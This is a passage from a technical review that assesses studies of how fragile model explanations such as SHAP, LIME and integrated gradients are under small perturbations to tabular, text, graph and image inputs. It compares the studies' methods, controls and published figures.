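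The ranking of the two model types is unstable too. Over five random seeds, the random forest had the higher ESI every time on UNSW-NB15, four times on phishing and on HIKARI-2021, and three times on NF-ToN-IoT. With Square Attack, a random search that fools XGBoost much more often, the order reversed on HIKARI-2021. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute the reversal to the normalisation, since XGBoost's absolute drift there was about ten times the random forest's. But TreeSHAP gives XGBoost's values in log-odds and the random forest's in probabilities. A 0.1 change in log-odds changes the probability by 0.025 for a row at 50%, but by only 0.001 for a row at 99%. The forest's drift was 0.008 to 0.010, so XGBoost's could be larger or smaller once both are in the same units.

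For the neural network, the drift grew steadily with the size of the change, as expected from a smooth model, and was largest in the columns with the steepest gradients. The network's explanations came from KernelSHAP with 200 samples per row, which is few for 48 columns, so sampling noise may account for part of the drift.

None of these measurements is a rank correlation or a top-$k$ overlap, so we can't tell whether an analyst would have seen a different list of important columns. *FMMO* (2026), a study of methods for detecting shifts in data, does compare rankings. Adding random noise to COMPAS, a data set about defendants' risk of reoffending, and to another data set did not change the most important columns according to TreeSHAP for either random forests or XGBoost.

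That result is for averages over a whole data set, which can stay the same however much the attributions for single rows change. In the tree example above, suppose one row moves from (51, 3) to (50, 4) and another moves the opposite way. Both explanations reverse, but the average over the two rows does not change.

### Attacks that search for a changed explanation

Two attacks on tabular models search for feature changes that alter the explanation but not the prediction. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, reran both on data about phishing, network intrusions, malware and fraudulent online shops, and neither worked well.

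Kuppa and Le-Khac published the older of the two attacks in 2020, targeting security classifiers. The attacker picks a target explanation and looks for a small change to the row that moves its explanation towards the target. To keep the altered rows realistic, the attack first builds an approximate map of where real rows and their explanations lie. According to Mia and Pritom, the original paper reported success for at least 97.5% of 1,000 malware samples.

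Mia and Pritom attacked explanations produced by integrated gradients and a related method for a neural network with one hidden layer of 64 units. They took 50 rows from each data set and counted an attack as successful if the class stayed the same and the new explanation came very close to the target. The attack succeeded on four rows (8%) for online shops and on none for the other three data sets. It was also slow, taking a little over two minutes per row for online shops and almost 27 minutes for malware.

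In the successful case shown, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations is 0.975. The attack met its own criterion for success, but the ranking hardly changed, so the example isn't evidence of a fragile attribution. The altered row also has fractions in two columns that count characters in a domain name.

The failure could still be partly due to the reimplementation, since Mia and Pritom found no published code and had to rebuild the attack from its description. Reaching a chosen target is also harder than causing any large change, which was the only goal of the attacks on text and graphs. The low success rate is therefore weak evidence that the explanations are stable.

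The other attack uses a genetic algorithm that Baniecki and Biecek published in 2022 to manipulate SHAP values. The algorithm rewards closeness to the target values and a similar order of the columns. Mia and Pritom allowed it to change only numerical columns. In their example, a logistic regression that detects malware, the rank correlation between the old and new explanations was 0.92. In the other cases it was between 0.95 and 1, although some altered values were far outside the range of the original data.

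They describe the changes in the example as swaps between neighbours, mainly at the bottom of the ranking, but some columns must have moved several places. Their malware data has 29 columns after processing, and swapping non-overlapping pairs of neighbours could lower Spearman's correlation only to 0.993, not to the 0.92 in the example. The search ran for only 20 iterations on the neural networks, compared with 500 on the linear and tree models.

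When preparing the data, Mia and Pritom removed columns until no two had a correlation above 0.35, which may have made the explanations more stable. In the tree example, $x_1$ and $x_2$ share the credit for a prediction that either could have produced alone, and this overlap lets the credit move between them. Correlated columns often overlap in this way, so removing them may give an attacker fewer ways to shift credit, though they didn't test this.

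### Recoding a column

People who prepare data often replace exact values with ranges, such as age bands, for reasons unrelated to explanations. Hwang, Bell and colleagues (2025) showed in *SHAP-based Explanations are Sensitive to Feature Representation* that this can change SHAP values considerably. In their example, a lender wrongly rejects Ann, who is 30. The other three applicants are 40, 50 and 40. Ann's age is unusual in this group, so it gets a high score. If the lender recodes age as "below 50" and "50 and above", Ann is in the same band as two of the others, and her age looks less important.

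To see the size of the effect, suppose a linear model's class score is a weight $w$ times age, plus terms for other columns. Ann is 30 and the average age is 40, so the SHAP value of her age is $w(30-40)=-10w$. If we replace each age with the median of its band, Ann's age becomes 40, the average rises to 42.5, and the SHAP value becomes $-2.5w$, a quarter of what it was. But the classifier then receives an age of 40 instead of 30, so it is no longer scoring the same application.

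Hwang and colleagues tested this with XGBoost on two sets of US census data from Virginia. One predicts whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars, and the other predicts public health insurance. For one person in the income data, dividing age into 12 equal ranges reduced its SHAP value from 0.99 to 0.37 and moved it from first to fifth place. Across the data, the rank of age changed by up to 20 places, and it often fell by three to five places when age had been the most important column. The data set has only eight columns, but a shift of 20 places is possible because the program splits each categorical column into one column per category. Part of the movement is therefore a change in the rank of age relative to single occupations or types of education.

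The classifier stayed the same in the single-person example. To measure shifts across the data, Hwang and colleagues retrained it for every new version of the age column, so those old and new explanations come from different models. In a second set of experiments, they looked for band boundaries that make age seem unimportant. They describe this set-up inconsistently, because in the methods section they train the classifier on exact ages and then keep it fixed, but in the formal statement of the attack they always train it on the recoded column.

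Fidelity is the share of people for whom the explanation still adds up to the original predicted class. On the income data, it was 88.6% with two age bands and 94.6% with seven. On the insurance data, it was between 94.4% and 97.4%. Merging categories of race kept fidelity at 98% or more, and on the insurance data, merging White and Black people into one category reduced the importance of race almost to zero.

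Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, separates these effects more carefully. He trained a random forest on the Adult data set, which contains US census records from 1994, and froze it. He then used KernelSHAP and LIME to explain its predictions for the same 120 people, both with their exact ages and with each age replaced by the midpoint of its band before the forest received it. He also reran each explainer on unaltered data with different random seeds to measure its noise.

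Patel proves that, for KernelSHAP, this is the same as explaining the unchanged model for a recoded person against recoded background data. KernelSHAP builds hybrid rows that take some columns from the person and the rest from a background row, and recoding age before or after mixing them gives the same result. So recoding changes both the input and the background data, whereas the attacks described so far change only the input. The equivalence doesn't hold for LIME, because it draws its altered copies from the exact ages and fits a straight line to a prediction that now changes in steps.

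The next table shows how the results depend on the bands. The "noise" columns give the median change in the score for age divided by the median change between two runs on unaltered data. The last column counts people whose class stayed the same but whose SHAP value for age changed by more than the 95th percentile of the noise.

| Age bands | People whose class changed | Median change in SHAP value | KernelSHAP: change / noise | LIME: change / noise | Same class, large SHAP change |
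|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 5.8% | 0.0215 | 59 | 3.2 | 94% |
| 5, equal width | 1.7% | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.59 | 73% |
| 10, equal width | 0.8% | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.06 | 52% |
| 3, equal numbers of people | 1.7% | 0.0062 | 17 | 1.2 | 90% |
| 5, equal numbers of people | 3.3% | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.99 | 85% |
| 10, equal numbers of people | 0.8% | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.10 | 45% |

The change is 59 times the noise, but it is only about two percentage points of probability. The noise is tiny because Patel's data has only 12 columns, which gives 4,096 subsets, and KernelSHAP sampled 1,500 of them. The change also comes from a large recoding, since three age bands of equal width assign age 29 to everyone under 41. With ten bands, nobody's age moves by more than about four years, and the typical change in the SHAP value is a tenth of a percentage point.

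The rankings hardly moved. The median Spearman correlation between the old and new order was at least 0.979 for both explainers, and the top three columns typically stayed the same. Even with three wide age bands, when age moved at least one place for 80% of people under KernelSHAP, the other columns kept their order. Hwang and colleagues found much larger changes, possibly because Patel kept each categorical column whole, used a different type of model, and didn't retrain it in the main experiment. When he trained a second forest on recoded ages, the typical change in the SHAP value for age roughly doubled.

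For LIME, Patel compared the recoded and unaltered versions with the same random seed, so both used the same altered copies, but he measured the noise between different seeds. A ratio below 1 therefore means that recoding changes the attributions less than rerunning LIME with a new seed does, though recoding may still have an effect.

KernelSHAP may also respond more than LIME because SHAP values must add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction, so any shift in the probability must change some column's score. LIME's linear model has a constant term that can absorb the shift. In Patel's data, people whose probability changed more also tended to have larger changes in the SHAP value for age, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.76. For LIME, the correlation was close to zero. Some of the change in SHAP values thus reflects changes in the prediction that were too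 small to flip the class.

### How this compares with text and graphs

There is much less evidence on tables than on text and graphs. The attacks on text and graphs covered hundreds of inputs, and most included a random control. For tables, only two attacks in this report searched for a changed explanation and required the predicted class to stay the same, and Mia and Pritom reran both. One succeeded on four of 200 rows, and the other left the rankings largely intact.

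The remaining experiments each meet only part of the definition. Rajhans and Khawarey averaged over rows whose class changed and over rows whose class didn't, and they report no rankings. Hwang and colleagues and Patel changed the background data along with the row. None of these studies searched for the most damaging small change to a valid row. For tree ensembles, such a search would take fairly little computation, because an attacker who changes one column only has to try one value between each pair of neighbouring thresholds.

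Evidence on credit models is especially scarce, although lending is a standard example in this literature. The closest results are Hwang and colleagues' invented case of Ann and their tests on income data. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2024), in *Why You Should Not Trust Interpretations in Machine Learning*, suggest part of the reason when they observe that attacks on explanations designed for one type of model have concentrated on neural networks for images. Their own attack, on insurance and COMPAS data, replaces the model and leaves the data unchanged, as do several of the better-known attacks on SHAP and LIME for tables.

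## Should the attribution have stayed the same?

A changed attribution is evidence of a fault in the attribution method only if the model worked the same way on both inputs, and an unchanged class doesn't guarantee that. In the decision-tree example, moving one column by one unit changed both SHAP values while the output stayed exactly the same, and both explanations were correct. Research on text and graph attacks nevertheless treats a changed attribution as a fault in the method.

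### The argument for a fault

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which reflect how the model actually reached its prediction. Nobody can observe that process directly, so researchers rely on assumptions to test for faithfulness. One that Jacovi and Goldberg found throughout the literature is the prediction assumption: on similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar. A method is therefore unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. Applied to an attack, the argument has four steps:

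1. The original and altered inputs are equivalent.
2. The model predicts the same class for both, so it reasoned alike on both.
3. A faithful attribution reflects the model's reasoning, so the two attributions should be alike.
4. They differ, so at least one of them is unfaithful.

Jacovi and Goldberg report this assumption without defending it. Their version is stricter than the one the attacks use because it requires similar outputs, not just the same class. Li, Geisler and colleagues, who built GXAttack, present the step from an unchanged prediction to unchanged reasoning as a hypothesis. They think small, prediction-preserving changes are very likely to preserve the essence of what the model has learned.

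Jacovi and Goldberg also object to drawing strong conclusions from single failures. An explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, so some inputs will always expose a mismatch. They want researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or region of inputs. By that standard, the average change under ordinary rewording matters more than the worst case an attacker can find.

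### Are the two inputs equivalent?

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang and Lee, 2022) checks whether word-swapping attacks use real synonyms. The paper starts with 4,140 AG News stories that the PWWS attack had altered to make BERT predict the wrong topic. PWWS takes replacements from WordNet, which groups synonyms by sense, but PWWS doesn't check which sense the word has in the sentence. In "I highly recommend it", for example, "commend" would fit, but WordNet also lists "urge" for a different sense of "recommend".

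Chiang and Lee used a program to identify the sense of each original word, then checked whether the replacement belonged to that sense. It did in 20% of the 26,600 swaps. In 75% the replacement belonged to another sense, and in 4% only the form of the word changed. The 20% may be too low, because the program can pick the wrong sense and a word from a neighbouring sense can still fit. PWWS also keeps the swaps that mislead the classifier, and odd words probably mislead it more often. An attack on explanations would select different swaps.

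Their second experiment is more relevant to attacks on explanations, because it examines the candidates before an attack selects from them. The table shows the average contents of a list of 30 candidates from each of two sources that attacks on explanations also use.

| Source of candidates | Synonyms, right sense | Synonyms, other sense | Opposites | Other forms of the word | None of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
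| Corrected word vectors | 0.22 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.55 | 27.22 |
| BERT filling in a hidden word | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.57 | 28.93 |

When word vectors supply the substitutes, at most about one word in five has a synonym of the right sense anywhere in its list. TextExplanationFooler uses only the 15 nearest words, but on average at least 12 of those would still be neither synonyms nor forms of the original word. Some of them may keep the meaning, since WordNet doesn't list every usable replacement, but Chiang and Lee describe most as unrelated.

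The filters remove few of these words. A sentence encoder gave nearly the same similarity whether Chiang and Lee replaced words with synonyms or with opposites. Even when they used random common words, similarity stayed above roughly 0.80, well over ExplainFooler's threshold of 0.5. When they put an average of 4.37 verbs per story into a wrong form, the grammar checker that Sinha and colleagues also use found an average of only 0.97 errors.

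The film review in which Ivankay and colleagues changed "milla power" to "milla wattage" also fails this test, because "wattage" can replace "power" only in the electrical sense.

People rated single swaps higher. Yang and colleagues obtained an average similarity rating of about 2.74 out of 3 for one swap, which means that between 13% and 26% of the ratings were below "high". This doesn't contradict Chiang and Lee, since a review with one odd word can still have much the same meaning overall. The ratings fell with more swaps, so results for single swaps pass this test best, and results for swaps of 40% or 50% of the words mostly fail it.

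### Does the same class mean the same reasoning?

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that an unchanged prediction doesn't show that the model's reasoning stayed the same, and they cite ExplainFooler as a study that makes this mistake. A classifier reduces a long calculation to one of a few labels, so different reasoning can produce the same label. With two classes, even a model that chose labels at random would give the same label half the time.

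To test this without relying on attributions, they built a model that shows which words it uses. One part selects a fixed share of the words, and another predicts the class from those words alone. They then swapped words as TextFooler does, but searched for the swaps that changed the selection most while the predicted class stayed the same. They counted a synonym as the same word as the original.

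The next table gives the overlap between the old and new selections as an F1 score, which is the share of words in common when the selections are the same size. Two random selections, each containing a fifth of the words, would score about 0.20. The task in MNLI is to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The dataset has one test set from the same sources as the training data ("matched") and one from other sources.

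| Data set | Words selected | Overlap, 10% swapped | Overlap, 20% swapped | Random selections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 20% | 0.32 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| MNLI, matched | 40% | 0.43 | 0.37 | 0.40 |
| MNLI, mismatched | 40% | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.40 |

With 20% of the words swapped, the old and new selections overlap about as much as two random ones. On SST-2, the new selection shared no word with the old one in 31.8% of the sentences at the 10% budget and 50.5% at the 20% budget. For those sentences, an attribution method that reported the same important words before and after the swap would be wrong.

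The experiment shows that a model's reasoning can change completely while the label stays the same, but not how often this happens in an ordinary classifier. A model that must either select or discard each word may be more prone to such changes than one that weighs all of them. TextFooler's swaps can also change the meaning of a sentence, so some of the new selections may be sensible for the changed sentence.

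#### Same class, different confidence

An easier check is whether the model's confidence stayed the same. The table shows the average probability of the correct class in ExplainFooler's SST-2 experiments, next to the rank correlation for integrated gradients. The third model is a BERT that Sinha and colleagues trained on both ordinary and attacked examples.

| Model | No swaps | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Rank correlation, under 10% of words | Rank correlation, 40–50% |
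|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| RoBERTa | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.42 |
| BERT, trained on attacks | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.53 | 0.14 |

DistilBERT becomes much less certain, so we would expect its attributions to change. RoBERTa's average confidence stays at 0.98, yet its attributions change about as much as DistilBERT's at the smallest budget. With an average that high, no more than about one sentence in 20 could have dropped to near 0.5. The BERT model loses less confidence than DistilBERT but has lower correlations. Falling confidence therefore can't be the main cause of the changes.

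Sinha and colleagues report a RoBERTa figure of 0.98 for every number of swaps on all three data sets, which is suspiciously regular. Their tables contain at least one apparent copying error, since LIME's rank correlations and top-50% overlaps on SST-2 are identical in all 45 cells. If the RoBERTa row is right, it is the best evidence in the paper that attributions change without a loss of confidence.

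Two inputs can have equal probabilities but different class scores, because probabilities depend only on the differences between scores. If a swap raises both scores in a two-class model by 1, the probabilities stay the same, but the integrated-gradients values for the predicted class's score must add up to 1 more than before (with the same baseline).

### A changed attribution that is correct

Suppose a GNN adds up the contributions of a node's neighbours, converts the total $s$ to a probability $1/(1+e^{-s})$, and predicts the class if $s$ is positive. Neighbour A contributes 1.0 and neighbour B contributes 0.8. An attacker adds neighbour C, which contributes 1.2, and could then add neighbour D, which contributes −1.2.

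| | Original graph | C added | C and D added |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| C | – | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| D | – | – | −1.2 |
| Total | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Probability of the class | 0.86 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Largest contribution | A | C | C and D, in opposite directions |

Adding C leaves the class the same but makes C's edge the most important. An explainer that still put A first would be wrong. A two-edge explanation changes from A and B to C and A, so an attack study would record a 50% change even though the explainer made no mistake. This displacement may account for some of the results of Li, Pang and colleagues.

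Adding D as well brings the total back to exactly 1.8, the same output as for the original graph, but the correct explanation is still different. Identical outputs therefore don't establish that the model reached them in the same way. But the order of A and B never changes, so comparing only the edges present in both graphs would show no fragility.

Liu and colleagues state that an explanation should be robust to changes that are irrelevant to the cause of a prediction and sensitive to changes in the cause itself, and this requirement fits the example. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) cites a similar definition, under which a stable explanation changes little when unimportant features vary. Applying this definition is circular, because we need a trustworthy attribution to know which features are unimportant.

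### Ways to tell a fault from a correct change

Fragile attributions are arguably a problem for users whether the model or the attribution method is the cause. Sinha and colleagues point out that an attacker could draw attention away from relevant words, and that this would be hard to detect because the labels don't change. The clinician in the example by Ghorbani and colleagues has a problem even if both explanations are faithful. But the remedy depends on the cause, because if the model itself responds differently to the two cases, switching to another faithful attribution method won't help.

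Yin, Shi and colleagues (2021) set tighter limits on the output in *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP*. They allow at most $k$ swaps and require the predicted class's output score to change by no more than $\tau$. Within those limits, they search for the version whose word ranking differs most from the original's. They tested BERT on 200 texts from each of three data sets and averaged the results over three trained models. The table gives Spearman correlations, and the last row is for random word scores.

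| Attribution method | SST-2 | Yelp | AG News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of the gradient | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Occlusion (blank out one word at a time) | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.61 |
| Gradient times input | 0.34 | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Random scores | −0.34 | −0.25 | −0.39 |

The last row is negative instead of zero because the search keeps the worst of many comparisons, as it does with LIME's sampling noise.

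The limit on the output didn't make the explanations stable. After a single swap on SST-2, Yang and colleagues, who required only that the class stay the same, found 0.48 for gradient times input and 0.64 for leaving out one word at a time. Those values are close to or above the ones here, although the two studies used different candidates and searches.

The classifiers and the limits were the same for every method, so the wide gaps between methods can't come from the model's reasoning alone. The more stable method isn't necessarily the more faithful one, since a method that returned the same ranking for every text would score 1 for stability. Yin and colleagues also removed the top-ranked words and measured how far the prediction fell. On SST-2, it fell by 0.50 for occlusion, 0.37 for the length of the gradient, 0.26 for gradient times input and 0.20 for random scores. Gradient times input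 does badly on both tests, which is fairly good evidence of a fault in the method.

The ranking of the other two is less certain. Ju and colleagues show that removal tests favour attribution methods that resemble them. They could make any of three methods rank first by changing how the test altered the words. Occlusion is almost a removal test itself, so its lead may be partly due to this bias.

**Measuring change in the model.** *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations* (2022) proposes dividing the relative change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representations or in its class scores. This avoids penalizing an explanation that changes because the model's behavior did. It can also be too lenient, since an internal layer can change in ways that don't affect later layers. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022) counts sensitivity as a fault only if the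 model is robust to a change and the explanation isn't. It also warns that a strict limit on how much explanations may change would make them insensitive to edits that alter the prediction.

Manna and Sett (2024), in *Faithfulness and the Notion of Adversarial Sensitivity in NLP Explanations*, look for a similar text that changes the model's output and check whether the explanation changes too. An explainer that always returns the same ranking would fail this test, even though it would pass every stability test.

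**Random controls.** A random control can't show whether a change is a fault, because a random edit can alter the model's reasoning too.

**Known answers.** Graphs with planted patterns come with a known explanation of how the data was generated, but it may not match how the GNN uses the data. Li, Geisler and colleagues found no notable difference in explanation accuracy between nodes the GNN classified correctly and nodes it misclassified. If the GNN relied on the planted pattern only when it was right, explanation accuracy should have been lower for the misclassified nodes.

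Ju and colleagues give a clearer example from reading comprehension. They trained a BERT model to answer multiple-choice questions about a document, then replaced the questions with blank text. The model kept its original answer 64% of the time. A person would mark the question as essential, but a faithful attribution for this model might well not.

GXAttack also changed the GNN's class probabilities, even though the predicted labels were stable. On six of the seven graphs, it shifted the probability of the predicted class 16 to 49 times as much as random flips did. The random flips could land anywhere in the graph, which inflates the ratio, but GXAttack's shifts are still too large to assume that the model's reasoning stayed the same.

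### Which results pass

The table applies three of these tests to the main results. "Class only" means that the attack had to keep the class the same but could otherwise change the output without limit.

| Result | Are the inputs equivalent? | Did the output hold? | Is the effect larger than that of random changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExplainFooler, DistilBERT | Doubtful | No | Yes, but random swaps cause over half of the drop |
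| ExplainFooler, RoBERTa | Doubtful | Yes, if the figures are right | Yes, but random swaps cause over half of the drop |
| Yang and colleagues, one swap | Mostly, by human ratings | Class only | No test with random synonyms |
| Yin and colleagues, gradient times input | Doubtful | Yes, within $\tau$ | Far from random scores, no comparison with random swaps |
| Atmakuri and colleagues, inflections | Mostly, though often ungrammatical | Class only | No random control |
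| Li, Pang and colleagues, edge flips | Not the same graph | Mostly, on average | Yes, about twice as large |
| GXAttack | Not the same graph | No | Yes, but a random explainer also loses accuracy |

None of these results passes all three tests. The case against gradient times input is the best supported, because the method does badly even when the output hardly changes and fails to find the words that matter most to the prediction. The case against integrated gradients depends heavily on the RoBERTa figures. The graph results on Tree Cycle, MUTAG and Reddit hold up best, because displacement alone can't account for them. But even there, the added edges also change how the GCN weights existing ones, so the new ranking may be correct.

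## Are attributions more fragile under discrete changes than in images?

Image experiments come closer to passing these tests than text and graph experiments, because an attacker can alter an image without anyone noticing while keeping the model's output almost constant. This makes image results a useful benchmark, though they also depend heavily on the measure used.

### What happens to image attributions

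Ghorbani and colleagues attacked the explanations of 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a compact image classifier, had labelled correctly. They ran the same attacks on a small network they trained on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 pixel images in ten classes. They tested gradient saliency, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, which compares each neuron's activity with its activity on a reference image and passes the differences back to the pixels.

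The attack could change every pixel by up to a fixed number of levels on the 0–255 scale. In each of 300 steps, it moved every pixel half a level up or down, whichever disturbed the attribution more. One version lowered the scores of the 1,000 highest-scored pixels, and another moved the scores' centre of mass. Of the images that still had the original label, the attack kept the one with the most disturbed attribution.

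Ghorbani and colleagues report most results as charts, but they give a number for their random control: when they randomly moved every pixel up or down by 8 levels, fewer than 30% of the top 1,000 pixels stayed in the top 1,000, on average, for all three methods. Both attacks changed the explanations far more than this noise did. Integrated gradients was the hardest method to disturb, and explanations were more stable on CIFAR-10 than on ImageNet. The attacks never changed the predicted label and hardly changed the model's confidence.

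Overlap can't fall below zero, so random noise alone reduced it more than 70% as much as the attacks did at that budget. But top-1,000 overlap exaggerates the change that a person would see. A 224 × 224 image, a common size for ImageNet classifiers, has 50,176 pixels, and two unrelated rankings would share only 2% of their top 1,000. If the top pixels fell at random places within the same object of 3,300 pixels, the overlap would be 30%. Ghorbani and colleagues found that random noise left the overall shape of the attributions largely intact. The shift in the centre of mass matched the visible change best.

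*FAR* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2020) gives exact values for integrated gradients. The attack took seven gradient steps from each of three starting points, and the authors averaged the results over three runs but had no random control. The table covers networks with ordinary training and adds the overlap expected by chance if the ranking is by pixel. MNIST contains handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and Restricted ImageNet groups some ImageNet classes into broad categories.

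| Data set | Pixels | Largest change per pixel (scale 0 to 1) | Top-k overlap after attack | Overlap by chance | Kendall's correlation after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.3 | 43% (k = 50) | 6% | 0.10 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 784 | 0.1 | 43% (k = 50) | 6% | 0.20 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 0.03 | 17% (k = 100) | 10% | −0.02 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 50,176 | 0.01 | 8% (k = 300) | 0.6% | 0.20 |

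Restricted ImageNet has the lowest overlap even though its attacker had the smallest budget, which fits the finding that ImageNet explanations are more fragile than CIFAR-10 ones. But its 8% overlap is about 13 times chance, while CIFAR-10's 17% is less than twice chance. Kendall's correlation also makes CIFAR-10 look more fragile, although the CIFAR-10 attacker could change each pixel three times as much as the Restricted ImageNet attacker.

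The random weights a network starts with can affect how fragile its attributions appear. Ivankay and colleagues trained the MNIST network from seven sets of starting weights. All seven versions classified about 99% of the digits correctly, but after an attack on gradient saliency, their top-k overlap ranged from 9% to 27% and their Kendall's correlation from 0.03 to 0.20. The results also varied with a setting that controls how the attack approximates the network's second derivatives. At extreme values, the attack failed to find good altered images, so a failed attack is weak evidence of stability for images too.

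### The curvature explanation

Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, gave images an explanation of the attacker's choice. In one example, a picture of a dog receives the explanation of a picture of a cat. With $h$ for the explanation, $h^t$ for the target explanation and $g$ for the network's outputs for all classes, the attack looks for an image $x'$ near $x$ that minimises

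$$\|h(x')-h^t\|^2+\gamma\,\|g(x')-g(x)\|^2 ,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the balance between the two terms. They used 100 ImageNet images for each of six attribution methods, with VGG-16, a standard image classifier. The predicted class never changed, and the median change in the whole set of outputs was about 0.001. A loss of confidence therefore can't explain these results, although it could explain part of the effect of some word swaps.

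Their explanation is geometric. The inputs that give a network the same class score form a surface, much as points of equal height form a contour line on a map. The gradient points at right angles to this surface. Where the surface bends sharply, a short move along it turns the gradient a long way. For a smooth network and a gradient $h$ scaled to length 1, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

$$\|h(p)-h(q)\|\le|\lambda_{\max}|\,d(p,q),$$

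where $p$ and $q$ are two nearby points on the surface, $d$ is the distance between them along it, and $\lambda_{\max}$ is its largest curvature in that area.

Suppose a contour line is a circle of radius 0.1, so its curvature is 10. Moving 0.1 along it turns the gradient by 57 degrees. The old and new normalized gradients differ by 0.96, just under the limit of curvature times distance, 10 × 0.1 = 1. On a circle of radius 10, the same move would turn the gradient by only about half a degree.

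Ghorbani and colleagues add that the number of pixels matters. Their simplest example is a model with score $S=g(w\cdot x)$, where $g$ is a curved function and the weights $w$ have a Euclidean norm of 1. If an attacker moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign, $w\cdot x$ changes by $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute weights. With $n$ equal weights, this is $\varepsilon\sqrt n$, or $224\varepsilon$ for 50,176 pixels and $4.5\varepsilon$ for 20 inputs. Moving each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in a random direction would typically change $w\cdot x$ by only about $\varepsilon$.

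In this model, though, every pixel's score grows or shrinks by the same factor, so neither the ranking nor the normalised scores that Ghorbani and colleagues compare would change. An attack can reorder the pixels only if the model adds up at least two such units with different weights.

The attribution method is not at fault in either explanation. Ghorbani and colleagues say that gradient saliency correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both images, and that the network itself is fragile. The same difficulty arises for text and graphs, even though the image experiments control the input and the output much better.

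### How discrete inputs differ

A viewer can't tell a perturbed image from the original, so it's reasonable to treat the two as equivalent. Word swaps are visible and can change a text's meaning, so some of the resulting change in attributions may be justified.

An attacker has more room to hold the output constant in images than in text. An image with 50,176 pixels has that many numbers to adjust, and keeping one class score fixed removes only one degree of freedom. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues found that the direction that changes the explanation most tended to be nearly perpendicular to the direction that changes the prediction most. A 20-word sentence with 15 candidates per word has only 300 neighbours that differ by one swap, and probably none of them has exactly the original score, so an attacker on text usually has to accept some change in the output.

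An image attacker can use one gradient to change every pixel at once. The greedy text attacks try one candidate word at a time and cover few combinations, so their lower bound on the largest possible change in attributions is probably looser than for images. *DARE* (2023) had to modify an image procedure for finding altered inputs before applying it to medical text, because text is discrete.

For image models, researchers can also bound the largest attribution change from above. *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations* (2023) proposes such a bound, noting that earlier training methods gave no guarantee covering every permitted perturbation. The gap between a proven upper bound and the lower bound from an attack measures the remaining uncertainty. The greedy text attacks supply only the lower bound.

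Spearman's correlation between two unrelated rankings of $n$ items averages 0, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n-1}$. If the top item falls to last place and the others keep their order, the correlation between the old and new rankings is $1-6/(n+1)$. The table applies both formulas to typical inputs.

| Input | Items | Scatter between unrelated rankings | Correlation after the top item falls to last |
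|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 20 | 0.23 | 0.71 |
| Average AG News story | 45 | 0.15 | 0.87 |
| CIFAR-10 image | 1,024 | 0.03 | 0.994 |
| ImageNet image | 50,176 | 0.004 | 0.9999 |

A correlation of 0.71 can mean that one word in a sentence moved in the ranking, but in a photograph it means that thousands of pixels did. (Neighbouring pixels often have similar scores, so the scatter for images is larger than the table suggests.) Averaging over 500 sentences reduces the scatter to about 0.01. But an attack picks the worst of many candidates, which makes scatter look like damage, as it did for the random word scores in the tests by Yin and colleagues.

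### Why the published figures can't be ranked

The next table compares one or two results from each domain. Tabular models have no comparable result because the two attacks that searched for a changed explanation mostly failed and had no random control.

| Result | Model | Budget | Measure | After random changes | After the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, Ghorbani and colleagues | SqueezeNet | Every pixel, up to 8 levels | Top-1,000 overlap | Under 30% | Lower still |
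| Images, *FAR*, Restricted ImageNet | ResNet | Every pixel, up to 2.55 levels | Kendall | Not tested | 0.20 |
| Text, ExplainFooler on SST-2 | DistilBERT | Under 10% of words | Spearman | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Graphs, Li, Pang and colleagues on MUTAG (GSAT) | GCN | Two edge flips | Overlap of five edges | 74% | 30% |

The perturbation budgets have no common unit. There is no set number of brightness levels that equals one synonym swap or one edge change, so a larger effect in one row may simply come from a larger change to the input. The rows also differ in their measures, models and attacks.

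Comparing only results for integrated gradients removes one of these differences. For normally distributed data, the Kendall's correlation of 0.20 on Restricted ImageNet would correspond to a Spearman's correlation of about 0.30. On SST-2, ExplainFooler lowered DistilBERT's correlation that far only when it changed 40–50% of the words. Taken at face value, these results suggest that image attributions are more fragile, since an invisible change to a photograph disrupts them as much as changing almost half the words in a sentence disrupts text attributions.

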